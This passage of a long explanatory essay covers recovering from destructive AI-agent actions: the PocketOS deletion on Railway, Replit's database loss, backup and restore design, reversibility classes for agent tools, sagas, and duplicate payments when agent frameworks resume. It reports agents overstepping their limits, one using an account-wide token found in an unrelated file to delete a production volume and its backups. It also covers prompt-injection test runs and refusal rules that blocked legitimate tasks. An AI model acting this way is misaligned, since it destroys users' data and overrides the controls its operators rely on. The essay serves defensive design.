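Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post within ten minutes of the deletion. The deletion had also removed the volume's backups, and the most recent copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental offices had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Companies that had signed up in the previous three months were still paying PocketOS but no longer had accounts in its database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

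Many press reports drew on this post and said that PocketOS had lost three months of data, but both sides later said the data had been recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post in which Crane announces that Railway has "recovered the data (thank God!)". Abdelwahab says the customer is "back up with all their data". The word "all" is Railway's, and neither side has published a count of records before and after.

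Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, quotes Crane as saying that Cooper restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirms the 30 minutes but counts them from when he and Crane got in touch on Sunday. The deletion was on Friday afternoon, so PocketOS went without its recent data for about two days. Most of that time passed before anyone who could restore the data was working on it.

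The recovered database presumably ended on Friday, while PocketOS had been running on the old backup since Saturday. Any bookings customers entered over the weekend would have been in the backup database but not the recovered one, so someone would have had to merge the two. Neither Crane nor Railway describes how they did this.

| | Lemkin's project, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
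| Access the agent used | The project's ordinary database connection | A token for the whole Railway account, found in an unrelated file |
| Copies that survived | Replit's checkpoint | A three-month-old backup and a recent copy held by Railway |
| Who restored the data | Lemkin's team | PocketOS from the old backup, then Railway from the recent copy |
| Time without recent data | About a day | About two days |
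| Reported lasting loss | No records; possibly some new code | No records, according to Railway; a weekend of disruption and manual work |

### Backups the agent could delete and backups the customer couldn't reach

The backups of PocketOS's volume weren't an outside control, because the agent could remove them with a token within its reach. When it asked Railway to delete the volume, Railway's system removed the backups in the same operation. Backups can therefore be lost even if an agent has no reason to attack them.

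Crane believes that Railway kept the backups inside the volume. He cites a warning still in Railway's *Backups* documentation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab says only that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that the data may still have existed. Either way, Crane had nothing recent to restore on Saturday morning.

Abdelwahab also says that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who haven't set up their own backups. The agent couldn't delete those copies, but only Railway could restore data from them, so PocketOS could benefit only if Railway chose to help and knew how.

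It isn't clear that other customers can count on the same help. In *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, a thread in Railway's support forum from before the PocketOS incident, an employee tells a customer that Railway holds a deleted volume for 48 hours and otherwise keeps no automatic snapshots or backups of volumes. After an outage in May 2026, another customer received an automated reply in *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart* saying that Railway had no internal snapshots of its databases. The disaster copies may exist without support staff offering them, or one of the statements may be wrong. A business shouldn't plan its recovery around these copies when Railway has given conflicting accounts of whether they exist.

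A later loss shows how narrow the protection is. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer posting as docrocket-mad asked for help 20 minutes after a command deleted the contents of a production database. The customer's business, which runs science classes for children in Atlantic Canada, had lost bookings, customer details and financial records, and had no backups on Railway. The customer didn't say in the post whether a person or an agent ran the command.

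The customer cited Abdelwahab's post and asked for the same recovery that PocketOS had received, but was told that the cases differed. PocketOS's agent had told Railway to delete a volume, and Railway had safeguards for that. In this case, the command had gone to the database program, which emptied its tables but left the volume intact, so it looked like ordinary use to Railway's systems. The customer closed the thread while trying to reconstruct the data from the database's log of changes, and said the PocketOS post had created the impression that Railway "protects against more than it does".

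An agent with a database password can do this. Lemkin's agent also deleted records through the database connection, and he got them back only because Replit's checkpoints included the database's contents.

### Delaying a deletion by 48 hours

Railway's main change was to delay deletions made through its API. Its dashboard already waited 48 hours before destroying a volume, so anyone who clicked the wrong button could cancel. API deletions took effect immediately because automated scripts had always relied on that. A reply in another forum thread, sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms that both routes now have the same grace period. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delays deleting the backups.

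With this delay in place, the agent's request would only have marked the volume for deletion. Crane noticed within ten minutes and could presumably have cancelled the deletion without waiting for Cooper. Railway applies the delay to every request, so it works regardless of what the agent was trying to do or how convincing its reasons were.

Forty-eight hours is short for a business that closes at weekends. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices, the delay runs out at 5 p.m. on Sunday, 16 hours before the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday. An operator who relies on the delay needs an alert that reaches someone outside working hours. The delay would also offer little protection if the agent's token could shorten it or empty the bin early.

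Crane also wanted a confirmation step, and suggested that the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent can supply a volume's name as easily as the rest of the request, and one with access to the user's inbox can click a link in an email. A text message to a phone that the agent can't read is better. The delay has an advantage over all three because it still helps when a person approves the wrong request.

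Delaying deletions has little effect on other kinds of damage, though. If an agent overwrites every price in a table with zero, there is no pending deletion to cancel, and the operator needs an earlier copy of the data.

### Copies in a separate account

That copy is safest in a different account, perhaps with a different company, and the account's credentials should never be on a machine where the agent runs. PocketOS's token covered everything in its Railway account, so a second backup inside that account might have been just as exposed. To check this, the operator can list every credential the agent could find, including forgotten ones in old files, and see whether any of them could delete the backup.

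Transferring the data to the second account usually requires a credential too. If the production server sends its backups there, it holds a key to that account, and an agent that gets into the server may find the key. The operator can limit the damage by using a key that can add new backups but not delete or overwrite old ones. Alternatively, a program in the second account can collect the data with read-only access to the production database, so the production server holds no key to the backups. Both arrangements cost more than a single account, and they create another copy of customers' personal data that somebody has to protect.

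Replit instead began giving apps separate databases for development and production, as Masad announced on 20 July 2025 in posts shown in LatestLY. According to SaaStr, the agent can reach only the development database by default. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that a new app starts with an empty production database and that developers move changes into it by hand.

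If this separation had been in place earlier, the agent's command would have hit test data. It protects production only while the agent stays out of production, but Digital Watch reports that Replit plans to let the agent help move data between the two environments. Masad also promised that the agent would search Replit's documentation and that users would get a mode for planning without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed both but doubted that a planning mode amounts to an enforced code freeze.

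Railway's other changes concern how agents connect to it. Abdelwahab recommends a server built for agents, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects the user chooses and keeps no token on the user's disk. That would have removed the file that PocketOS's agent found. The server also offers only predefined tools, which limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far when he says that predefined tools mean "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

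### Testing a restore before it's needed

Neither customer knew beforehand what they could restore. While his data was missing, Lemkin had to find out whether rollback covered databases, and he could ask only the agent that had deleted the data. He would already have known if he had tried rollback once on an unimportant project.

PocketOS could probably have restored one of the volume's own backups on an ordinary day, but Crane would not have learned from that test what happens when the volume is gone. In a better test, the staff assume that the agent has used every credential on the developer's machine as destructively as possible, then try to get the service running from whatever is left. PocketOS would have found that it had only a three-month-old copy, and could have fixed that before the real deletion.

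How useful such a rehearsal is depends on how the provider's restore feature works. When a Railway customer restores a backup, Railway puts it on a new volume, keeps the old volume in the project, and waits for the customer to review the change before switching over. This makes a mistaken restore easy to reverse. But Railway restores a backup only into the project and environment it came from, so a customer can't use the feature to rehearse in a separate test environment or to recover after the whole project has disappeared.

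How often the provider makes backups and how long it keeps them limit what a restore can recover. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. A business with only daily backups can lose up to a day of bookings. If the business takes a week to notice that an agent has been corrupting records, every remaining daily backup may contain the corruption. With all three schedules, it can restore an older backup, but it will lose more of its recent work.

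Replit offers finer control for production data. Its *Data recovery* page describes restoring to a chosen point in time, with seven days of history on the Core plan. Another version of the page describes daily backups that a user restores by typing "restore". The current data survives the restore, but the user needs Replit's support staff to get it back. Someone who picks the wrong backup could therefore have to wait for the provider, as Crane did.

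### What the checkpoints in coding tools cover

Coding tools advertise checkpoints as a way to undo an agent's mistakes, but the word covers quite different things.

| Tool | What a checkpoint saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent development kit | Files that the agent changes through three editing tools | Files changed by shell commands, and all remote data |
| Docker's agent | The state of the working directory | Files elsewhere on the computer, and all remote data |
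| Replit | Code, other project files, the conversation and the development database | The production database, which has its own backups |

Replit's checkpoints save the most, because Replit hosts the code and the database together. According to a summary of Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, they capture the entire state of a project. Since Replit separated the databases, that state no longer includes the live data. Rollback recovered Lemkin's customer records, but a user in the same position would now need the point-in-time restore.

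A rollback on Replit can also remove evidence. According to the guide quoted in The Stack, a rollback resets the conversation with the agent along with the code and the data. That conversation is often the most convenient record of what the agent did and why the user asked for it, so an operator should save a copy before rolling back. Lemkin's screenshots on X preserved part of his conversation.

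None of the three tools could have restored PocketOS's database from a checkpoint of local files, because Cursor's agent was working on a developer's machine and the reservations were on Railway's servers. Restoring that whole machine would have brought back the program that reads the reservations and the file containing the token, but not the reservations.

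## Which agent actions can be undone

Lemkin's team could restore its deleted database itself, but PocketOS had to wait for Railway. Whether anyone can undo an agent's action therefore depends on both the action and who holds which copies of the data.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are. A program can then look up an action's class before the action runs, and ask for approval only when a mistake would be hard to repair. The study is a small preprint from November 2026. Both authors work at Two Much Labs in Singapore, one of them reviewed the ratings, and the recovery tests use a few short texts written for the tests.

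### Five classes and three conditions

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | The operator can put the earlier state back exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which a later command can remove | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
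| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the result or make up for it | Sending a document to a customer | Never act without approval |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The operator must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

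PocketOS's deletion did not meet the condition about writing the data back, because only Railway could restore the recent copy, so the deletion is R3 at best. The wholesaler's ten emails did not meet the condition about outsiders. The manager could have deleted them from the sent folder, leaving the mailbox exactly as it was before, but the customers would still have read that their accounts were closed.

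The classes measure how hard an action is to undo, not how much harm it does. A birthday greeting to a client is R4 because nobody can unsend it. Overwriting a hospital's staff rota may be R1, yet a ward could be short of nurses before anyone restores the file. Waghmare and Sufi therefore want operators to keep separate limits based on severity. They also assume that a tool does what the agent asked, so their classes don't cover a tool that malfunctions.

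One tool can fall into several classes depending on how the agent uses it. Each tool has a base class for its broadest effect, and rules lower that class for narrow, harmless uses, such as previewing a file edit without saving it. These rules are easy to get wrong. A database query that starts with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data, so the first word doesn't prove the query is safe. Any tool the program doesn't recognise gets class R4.

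An operator can also lower an action to R1 by saving the earlier state first. The operator must declare what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it, and the copy must be confirmed before the action runs. If the copy fails, the action returns to its original class. The classification program only checks for the confirmation. It doesn't make the copy and can't establish that it is complete.

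### Draft ratings of 536 tools

The paper rates 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The ratings, made with help from AI, put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools outside R0, 57% are in R4, the least reversible class, and only 15% are in R1, which allows exact restoration.

These shares describe a catalogue of tools, and the mix of actions agents actually take may be quite different. An agent might read a thousand files for every message it sends. The base class also reflects the worst a tool can do, so some uses of an R4 tool may be easy to reverse.

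Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and settled on a class for 148. He rated the first nine one by one, with explanations. For the other 139, he approved in batches ratings that an AI had proposed. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools.

| Draft class | Tools rated in the review | Same class | Less reversible | More reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
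| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The 75 out of 148 (51%) isn't a measure of accuracy, because nobody established the correct ratings by testing what all these tools do. The review also wasn't independent, because a coauthor carried it out and AI contributed to both sets of ratings. At least one of the AI's suggestions was clearly wrong. It rated a browser search tool R0, missing that the tool can write its results to a file.

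The sample also lowers the match between the two sets of ratings, because it includes every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, where the ratings mostly agree. Weighting each class by its size in the full catalogue would raise the match to roughly 74%, though that still wouldn't measure accuracy.

The result for R1 is the most worrying, because an agent may make changes in this class first and tell the user afterwards. The review kept only one of the 31 tools in that class. Some of the disagreement comes from questions the definitions leave open, such as whether an automatic notification to a colleague counts as an outsider seeing the change. Two careful people could therefore put the same tool in different classes.

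MCP lets a tool's developer declare whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy data and whether it interacts with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi used these declarations to sort 481 tools into their classes, and 118 ended up in a different class than in their draft. None ended up in R2, because developers cannot declare that a second action can compensate for the first. The MCP specification also warns against relying on declarations from untrusted sources.

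### When restoring a file erases a colleague's work

Suppose an agent edits a shop's information page and changes the delivery time from 3 days to 30 by mistake. An hour later, a colleague updates the opening hours on the same page. Someone then notices the wrong delivery time and wants to undo the agent's edit.

| Version of the page | Delivery time | Opening hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's edit | 3 days | 9 to 5 |
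| After the agent's edit | 30 days | 9 to 5 |
| After the colleague's edit | 30 days | 9 to 6 |
| After restoring the saved copy | 3 days | 9 to 5 |
| After a three-way merge | 3 days | 9 to 6 |

Restoring the copy of the page saved before the agent's edit corrects the delivery time but silently discards the colleague's new opening hours. To avoid this, a three-way merge compares the saved copy with the agent's version to find what the agent changed, and the agent's version with the current page to find what the colleague changed. It then reverses the agent's change and keeps the colleague's, as long as the two don't overlap.

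The study tested this case with four short text files that differed in their characters and line endings. When nobody had edited the file after the agent, all the methods restored it exactly. When someone had edited a separate paragraph, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work in all four files, while the merge preserved it in all of them. A more cautious method, which restores the copy only if the file is unchanged since the agent's edit, changed none of the files, so the later work was kept but the agent's mistake also remained.

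If the colleague had edited the same line as the agent, the merge couldn't separate the two changes, so it stopped without altering the file. A person would then have to decide what the line should say. When the researchers made the initial copy unavailable in another test, the program treated the edit as R4 and held it back.

A merge compares text, so it can miss that one passage depends on the meaning of another. If the colleague had added a paragraph apologising for the month-long wait, the merge would restore the 3-day delivery time and keep the apology. The tests also ran the edits one after another, so they don't cover someone saving the file during the restoration.

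### Undoing Git and database commands

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six tools for Git and SQLite, a database that keeps its data in a single file. They tried 16 situations with two texts each and got the same results when they repeated all of them.

Git's commit command was rated R1 because a second command, a soft reset, undoes the commit and leaves the files as they are. This worked for an ordinary commit. When the user was in the middle of merging two branches, the reset restored the files and the branch but lost the markers that record the unfinished merge, so Git would treat the user's next commit as an ordinary one. The R1 rating therefore needs an exception for commits made during a merge.

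Undoing the latest commit also goes wrong if someone else has committed since the agent did. In one test, the reset removed a colleague's later commit from the branch and left the agent's mistake there, though the colleague's file survived on disk. When the researchers added a check that the latest commit was still the agent's, it stopped the reset.

The agent created a table in SQLite, and the researchers undid this by deleting it. Deleting a plain table returned the database to its earlier state, but deleting a table that numbers its rows automatically left behind an empty internal table. This leftover is harmless, but it is why creating a table is R2 rather than R1. When a colleague had added a row before the deletion, that row was lost too. The database then matched its original state, so a test that checked only for this match would have passed despite the lost row.

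Changing existing rows is R4 in the draft. SQLite saves the change before the tool returns its answer, so the database's own rollback command has nothing left to cancel. An operator who saved the old values beforehand can still reverse the change with a condition attached. Suppose an agent changed the price of product 7 from 40 to 4. This command restores it:

`UPDATE products SET price = 40 WHERE id = 7 AND price = 4`

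If a colleague has already corrected the price to 45, no row meets the condition and the command does nothing. In the researchers' tests, conditional commands like this preserved later changes to other rows and to the same row. The wholesaler's staff could reverse the 290 wrong database changes this way. But if a colleague had reviewed the price of 4 and deliberately kept it, the command would still overwrite it.

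Closing a browser tab gave even less consistent results. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in an editor with formatting buttons did not come back in any of the three. The draft rates closing a tab R3, but whether the user can recover the text depends on the browser and the website.

### Sagas and compensating transactions

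Decades before AI agents, database researchers faced the conflict between undoing one change and keeping later ones. A transaction is a group of database operations that takes effect completely or not at all. To guarantee this, a database usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends, so a transaction that lasts for hours makes anyone else who needs those records wait.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed dividing a long transaction into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Other people can use the database between the steps. Each step T has a compensating transaction C that cancels its effect. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

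- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, if every step succeeds
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, if the saga stops after step j

If a system books three flights for a customer's trip as a saga and the third booking fails, it cancels the second flight and then the first. The last step needs no compensating transaction because its success completes the saga.

The airline example in Garcia-Molina and Salem's paper shows why compensation can't just write back the old value. Say a flight has 100 reservations and the saga adds one, making 101. Three other customers then book, which brings the total to 104. If the saga fails and the system writes back 100, the total no longer includes those three bookings. The compensation in the paper subtracts one instead, which leaves the correct total of 103.

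Even a good compensation can leave some of the original action's effects on other people's work in place. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* covers cases where other transactions have already read the changed value before someone tries to undo the change. Its method keeps the results of those transactions and brings the database to a consistent state, which may differ from the state it would have reached without the mistake. For example, if a customer saw a full flight and booked with another airline, cancelling the reservation that filled the plane doesn't reverse the customer's other booking.

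Someone has to write each compensation for a particular application, according to Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*. Microsoft also recommends making the steps safe to repeat, so that a compensation that fails halfway can be rerun. For example, "Cancel booking 4821" is safe to repeat because the second attempt finds the booking already cancelled, whereas running "Subtract one reservation" twice frees two seats.

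Few AI agent designs include any of this. Of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents*, only 27 offer any form of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only reset an agent's memory, while others compensate for half-finished tasks or try to reverse outside effects such as payments. The count is uncertain because two people independently labelled a sample and agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked as offering rollback. Still, labelling errors can't explain the gap between 27 and 269. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery from a corrupted agent state succeeded, or what resources it took.

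### Is a sent email compensable or irreversible?

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, build on sagas to study what happens when a user changes the instructions while an agent is working. They use four classes:

- **Idempotent** actions leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file.
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file and then deleting it.
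- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- **Irreversible** actions have no affordable remedy, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

The names correspond roughly to R0, R1, R2 and R4, but the two papers classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate message to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete it later. R4 is the safer choice for deciding when to ask a person, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the disclosure of a salary list. After the email is sent, "compensable" is more useful because it prompts the operator to look for a remedy.

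The formal definition of a reversible action *a* is that it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ for which

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) = id

In words, running the action and then its inverse leaves everything as it was. The equation applies only when nothing else happens in between. Deleting a table is an exact inverse of creating it until a colleague adds a row, which the deletion would also remove. A class assigned before the action can't account for such later changes, so the operator has to check again before undoing anything.

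Two of the paper's results about changed instructions follow almost immediately from these definitions. If the new instructions conflict with a compensable action the agent has already taken, someone has to bear the expense of compensating for it, however clever the agent is. If they conflict with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy them. These results support the practical advice to give tools a cancel function and leave irreversible steps until last. For example, an agent organising a conference should book the cancellable room before it sends the invitations. If the user changes the date in between, the agent can cancel the room for a fee and has no invitations to correct.

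The paper is less convincing when it predicts what share of a task's actions will be neither idempotent nor reversible. It assumes this share will be at least as large as the share of available tools that are neither. If an agent has ten tools and only the email tool is in this group, the paper's method predicts that at least 10 of every 100 actions will be emails. In practice the agent might send no emails or a hundred, because the set of tools an agent has is a poor guide to how often it uses each one.

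The paper also tests a rule for adapting to new instructions. The agent returns to the point just before its first conflicting action, compensates for what it did after that, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as those from starting over, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps. The tools were simulated and came with class labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether real cancellations work or whether the labels were correct.

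### Asking before an action that is hard to undo

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to see how often the classes would interrupt an agent. The runs come from two public tests. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, and tau-squared-bench simulates customer service. Of the runs, 1,209 had no attack and 949 had one.

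The paper compares three rules for deciding when to ask. One asks only before high-severity actions, and another asks before any action that writes data. The third, the paper's own session guard, uses the classes but also treats any action that could send data out as R4 once the agent has read data, unless the operator has approved the destination.

| Rule | Attack actions it would have paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in the 1,209 runs without an attack |
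|---|---|---|
| High severity only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard would have paused 11 more attack actions than the rule for writes, but it would also have required nine more requests. All 11 depend on treating a web page visit as a possible leak, which is sensible because an agent can put stolen text into the address it visits. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard paused 18 actions, the same as the rule for writes. The finer distinctions between the classes therefore did not increase the number of attack actions paused.

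The 29 actions also come from only some of the 47 runs in which the attack succeeded. The researchers left out the other 18 runs because they couldn't link the success to a particular action. A pause would have helped only if the person then refused the action, and replaying old recordings can't show how the person would have answered or what the agent would have tried next.

The number of requests is a bigger problem than the small difference between the rules suggests. The guard would have paused about 22% of all the agent's actions in the runs without an attack. Only 119 of the 770 such runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a request. That many requests could cause approval fatigue, as Claude Code's prompts did. Saving a copy before a file edit removed only one request from the runs without an attack, because few of their actions were edits to private files.

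Automatically refusing such actions would spare people the prompts, but it can stop an agent from doing its job. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that looks for a way to undo each action before the action runs. The program scores each undo step from 0 to 1 and refuses the action if the lowest score is below 0.80. A cancellation that its developers trust fully but mark down by 0.3 for its fee scores 0.70, so the program refuses the booking.

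Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the retail tasks, the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues caution that these scores don't measure how much harm the refusals prevented. The scores do show that refusals can stop an agent from completing its tasks, since customers often want things done that can't be fully undone, such as placing an order or paying a refund.

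## What happens when a restored agent resumes work

An operator can restore the agent itself as well as the files and records it changed. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that supplies much of the harness. Many frameworks save checkpoints of a running agent, which hold its conversation, plan and progress. If the program crashes or stops to wait for approval, the framework loads a checkpoint and the agent continues from there. A user can also rewind an agent to an earlier checkpoint to have it try a different approach.

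After a rewind, the agent's own records stop at the checkpoint, but the bank, the mail server and the database still hold everything it did later, so it may repeat some of those actions. Restoring only the database leaves the agent's conversation describing changes that no longer exist.

### An invoice paid twice

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. A manager approves invoice 731, for €500 worth of brochures, and the framework saves a checkpoint. The agent pays it, but its program crashes before the framework saves another checkpoint.

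| Event | Invoice 731 in the agent's state | Payments at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The framework saves a checkpoint | Approved, unpaid | None |
| 2. The agent pays | Paid | €500 |
| 3. The program crashes | Lost | €500 |
| 4. The framework restores the checkpoint | Approved, unpaid | €500 |
| 5. The agent pays again | Paid | €1,000 |

The model makes no mistake at step 5, because its job is to pay invoices that are approved and unpaid.

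The framework could instead record the invoice as paid just before the agent sends the money. A crash between these steps would leave the supplier unpaid, and the restored agent would skip the invoice. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) concludes that no order of saving and acting can keep the agent's state consistent with the outside world. It recommends relying on something outside the agent, such as a lasting record of its effects or a service that recognises repeated requests.

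The restored agent could also check with the bank whether a payment went through before retrying it, but this fails if the bank is slow. If a payment takes ten seconds to appear and the agent checks after five, it finds nothing and pays again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) proves that no recovery rule based only on such checks can guarantee exactly one payment when a service may complete a request late. The paper still counts a second payment as a double charge if the agent later refunds it.

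### Idempotency keys and reworded requests

An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. "Idempotent" here means safe to repeat, like a command to cancel booking 4821. The service stores the key with the result of the first request. When the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without repeating the work.

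Stripe, a payments company, also compares the repeated request with the original and returns an error if the contents differ. It may delete a key after 24 hours, and once the key is deleted, it treats a request that reuses it as new. If a connection fails before a response arrives, Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to retry with the same key and contents for up to 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened to the original request. An agent that crashes on Friday evening and resumes on Monday morning is already past the 24-hour limit.

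These rules depend on the sender being able to repeat its request exactly. An ordinary program can do this, but a language model writes each request from scratch. After a restore, it may give the same payment a new reference number, and the bank then treats it as a separate payment. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't fully prevent this, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

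Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence*, using Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that recognised repeat payments by their reference number. The bank recorded a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Its check gave no protection once the model had written a new reference number. Because the researchers had placed the checkpoint just before the payment, the result doesn't show how often restores cause duplicates in ordinary use.

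A harness can compute the key itself, but the result depends on what goes into it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses this formula:

key = hash(agent, type of action, contents of the request, time window)

A hash function turns text into a short code, and even a small change in the text gives a different code. If the model describes the first payment as "Brochures, invoice 731" and the retry as "Invoice 731 for brochures", the keys differ, so the bank makes both payments. The keys also differ if the retry falls in a new time window.

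*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key only from fields that a tool's specification lists, which could be the supplier and the invoice number. Listing too few fields causes the opposite error. If the specification listed only the supplier and the amount, the service would treat a second genuine €500 invoice from the same supplier as a repeat and leave it unpaid.

It seems safest for the harness to create the key once, save it with the complete payment request before the first attempt, and resend that saved request after a crash, so the model can't reword it. The service still has to accept keys, and interfaces for agents don't always require one. According to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), the web interface of a checkout protocol called ACP requires a key, but the protocol's MCP version accepts a request to complete a purchase without one. In the paper's formal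 model, repeating such a request can repeat both the order and the payment.

### How five frameworks resume

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, sets out what a framework should guarantee when it resumes a run, and tests five widely used frameworks against it. The contract has six main requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the last saved state |
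| Effect exactly-once | No outside action happens twice within one branch of the run |
| Fork determinism | If a person goes back to a question and changes the answer, the new branch follows the new answer |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save data that doesn't have the expected form |
| Consume-once | A person's answer takes effect once, even if it arrives twice |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from identical records make the same choice about what to repeat |

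Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. Suppose a framework receives "approve" twice for the same payment. The second message may be an accidental duplicate, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request for a second branch, which it should carry out. Khan proves that no framework can handle both cases correctly unless the message contains information that distinguishes them.

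Most of the tests use fixed Python programs instead of a language model, so the results don't depend on a model's output. The programs count their outside effects in a record that the framework doesn't control.

| Framework | Result |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Repeated finished work after a crash, ignored a changed answer, and saved invalid data without a warning |
| CrewAI | Repeated finished work, although the documentation of its checkpoint feature says it won't |
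| LlamaIndex Workflows | Repeated the work before a pause in one design, as its documentation warns; a two-step design passed |
| pydantic-graph | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat | Met the three requirements tested, and rejected altered data with an error |

In the CrewAI test, the first step adds 1 to a counter and the second adds 10, so the correct total is 11. Khan made the second step crash and then resumed the run. One of CrewAI's two restore features repeated the first step and finished at 12, so the mistake was visible in the total. The other, the checkpoint feature, also repeated the first step but restarted the counter from zero, so it finished at 11. Only the separate record of effects showed that the step had run twice. If that step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice while CrewAI's own state looked correct.

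When LangGraph resumed after a pause for approval, it reused the results of finished tasks, but after a crash it repeated a task whose result it had already saved. Khan found the same failures with in-memory storage, SQLite and PostgreSQL. The faulty logic is in code that all three share, so switching databases doesn't help.

When someone returned to an approval in LangGraph and changed the answer, the framework saved the new answer but acted on the old one. Khan repeated this test with live agents on two Claude models, and LangGraph ignored the changed answer in all 80 runs. In one live test, the agent's tool ran a second time with the value from the first answer. A manager who goes back to correct an approved amount could cause a second payment of the wrong amount.

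Khan tested particular versions from July 2026 and makes no claim about how often these failures occur in practice. But the results show that "resume" can behave differently from one framework to another, so a program that is safe on one may duplicate payments when moved to another.

### One approval and sixteen effects

A waiting run can also resume several times at once, such as when two servers both receive the manager's answer. Khan tested this by having up to 16 processes resume the same waiting LangGraph step. When all 16 started together, the step ran 16 times in each of ten repetitions, on both SQLite and PostgreSQL. If the step had paid an invoice, a single approval would have led to 16 payments.

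LangGraph may accept another copy of the answer while the step is still running, even if the processes start at different times. The risk is therefore greater for slow steps, such as a bank transfer or a call to a model.

Khan's fix is a package called REMIT, which sits between LangGraph and its database. When a process reads the checkpoint, REMIT tries to add a row for that approval to the shared database, which accepts only one row per approval. One process succeeds, and REMIT blocks the others before they run anything. In the tests, the step ran once in each of the ten repetitions on each database. An earlier design rejected the second process when it tried to save its answer, but LangGraph saves the answer while the step is already running, so the rejection came after the duplicate effect.

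Developers have to turn this protection on themselves, because LangGraph reads a checkpoint the same way whether it is about to act or someone only wants to inspect the run. Once the protection is on, if a developer inspects a waiting run without marking the request as an inspection, that request uses up the approval.

REMIT also makes LangGraph follow a changed answer and reject invalid data. Khan doesn't list repeated work after a crash among the failures REMIT repairs. DBOS, a workflow engine that records each step's result in a database, passed every test Khan ran on it, but took 2.9 to 5 times as long to respond to an approval. Even DBOS can't determine whether a bank completed a payment if the connection fails before the bank's reply arrives, so the payment still needs an idempotency key.

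Khan wrote the contract, the tests and the repair, and the repeat runs on other machines aren't an independent check. The evidence for REMIT would be stronger if someone else reproduced the results.

### A log of irreversible calls

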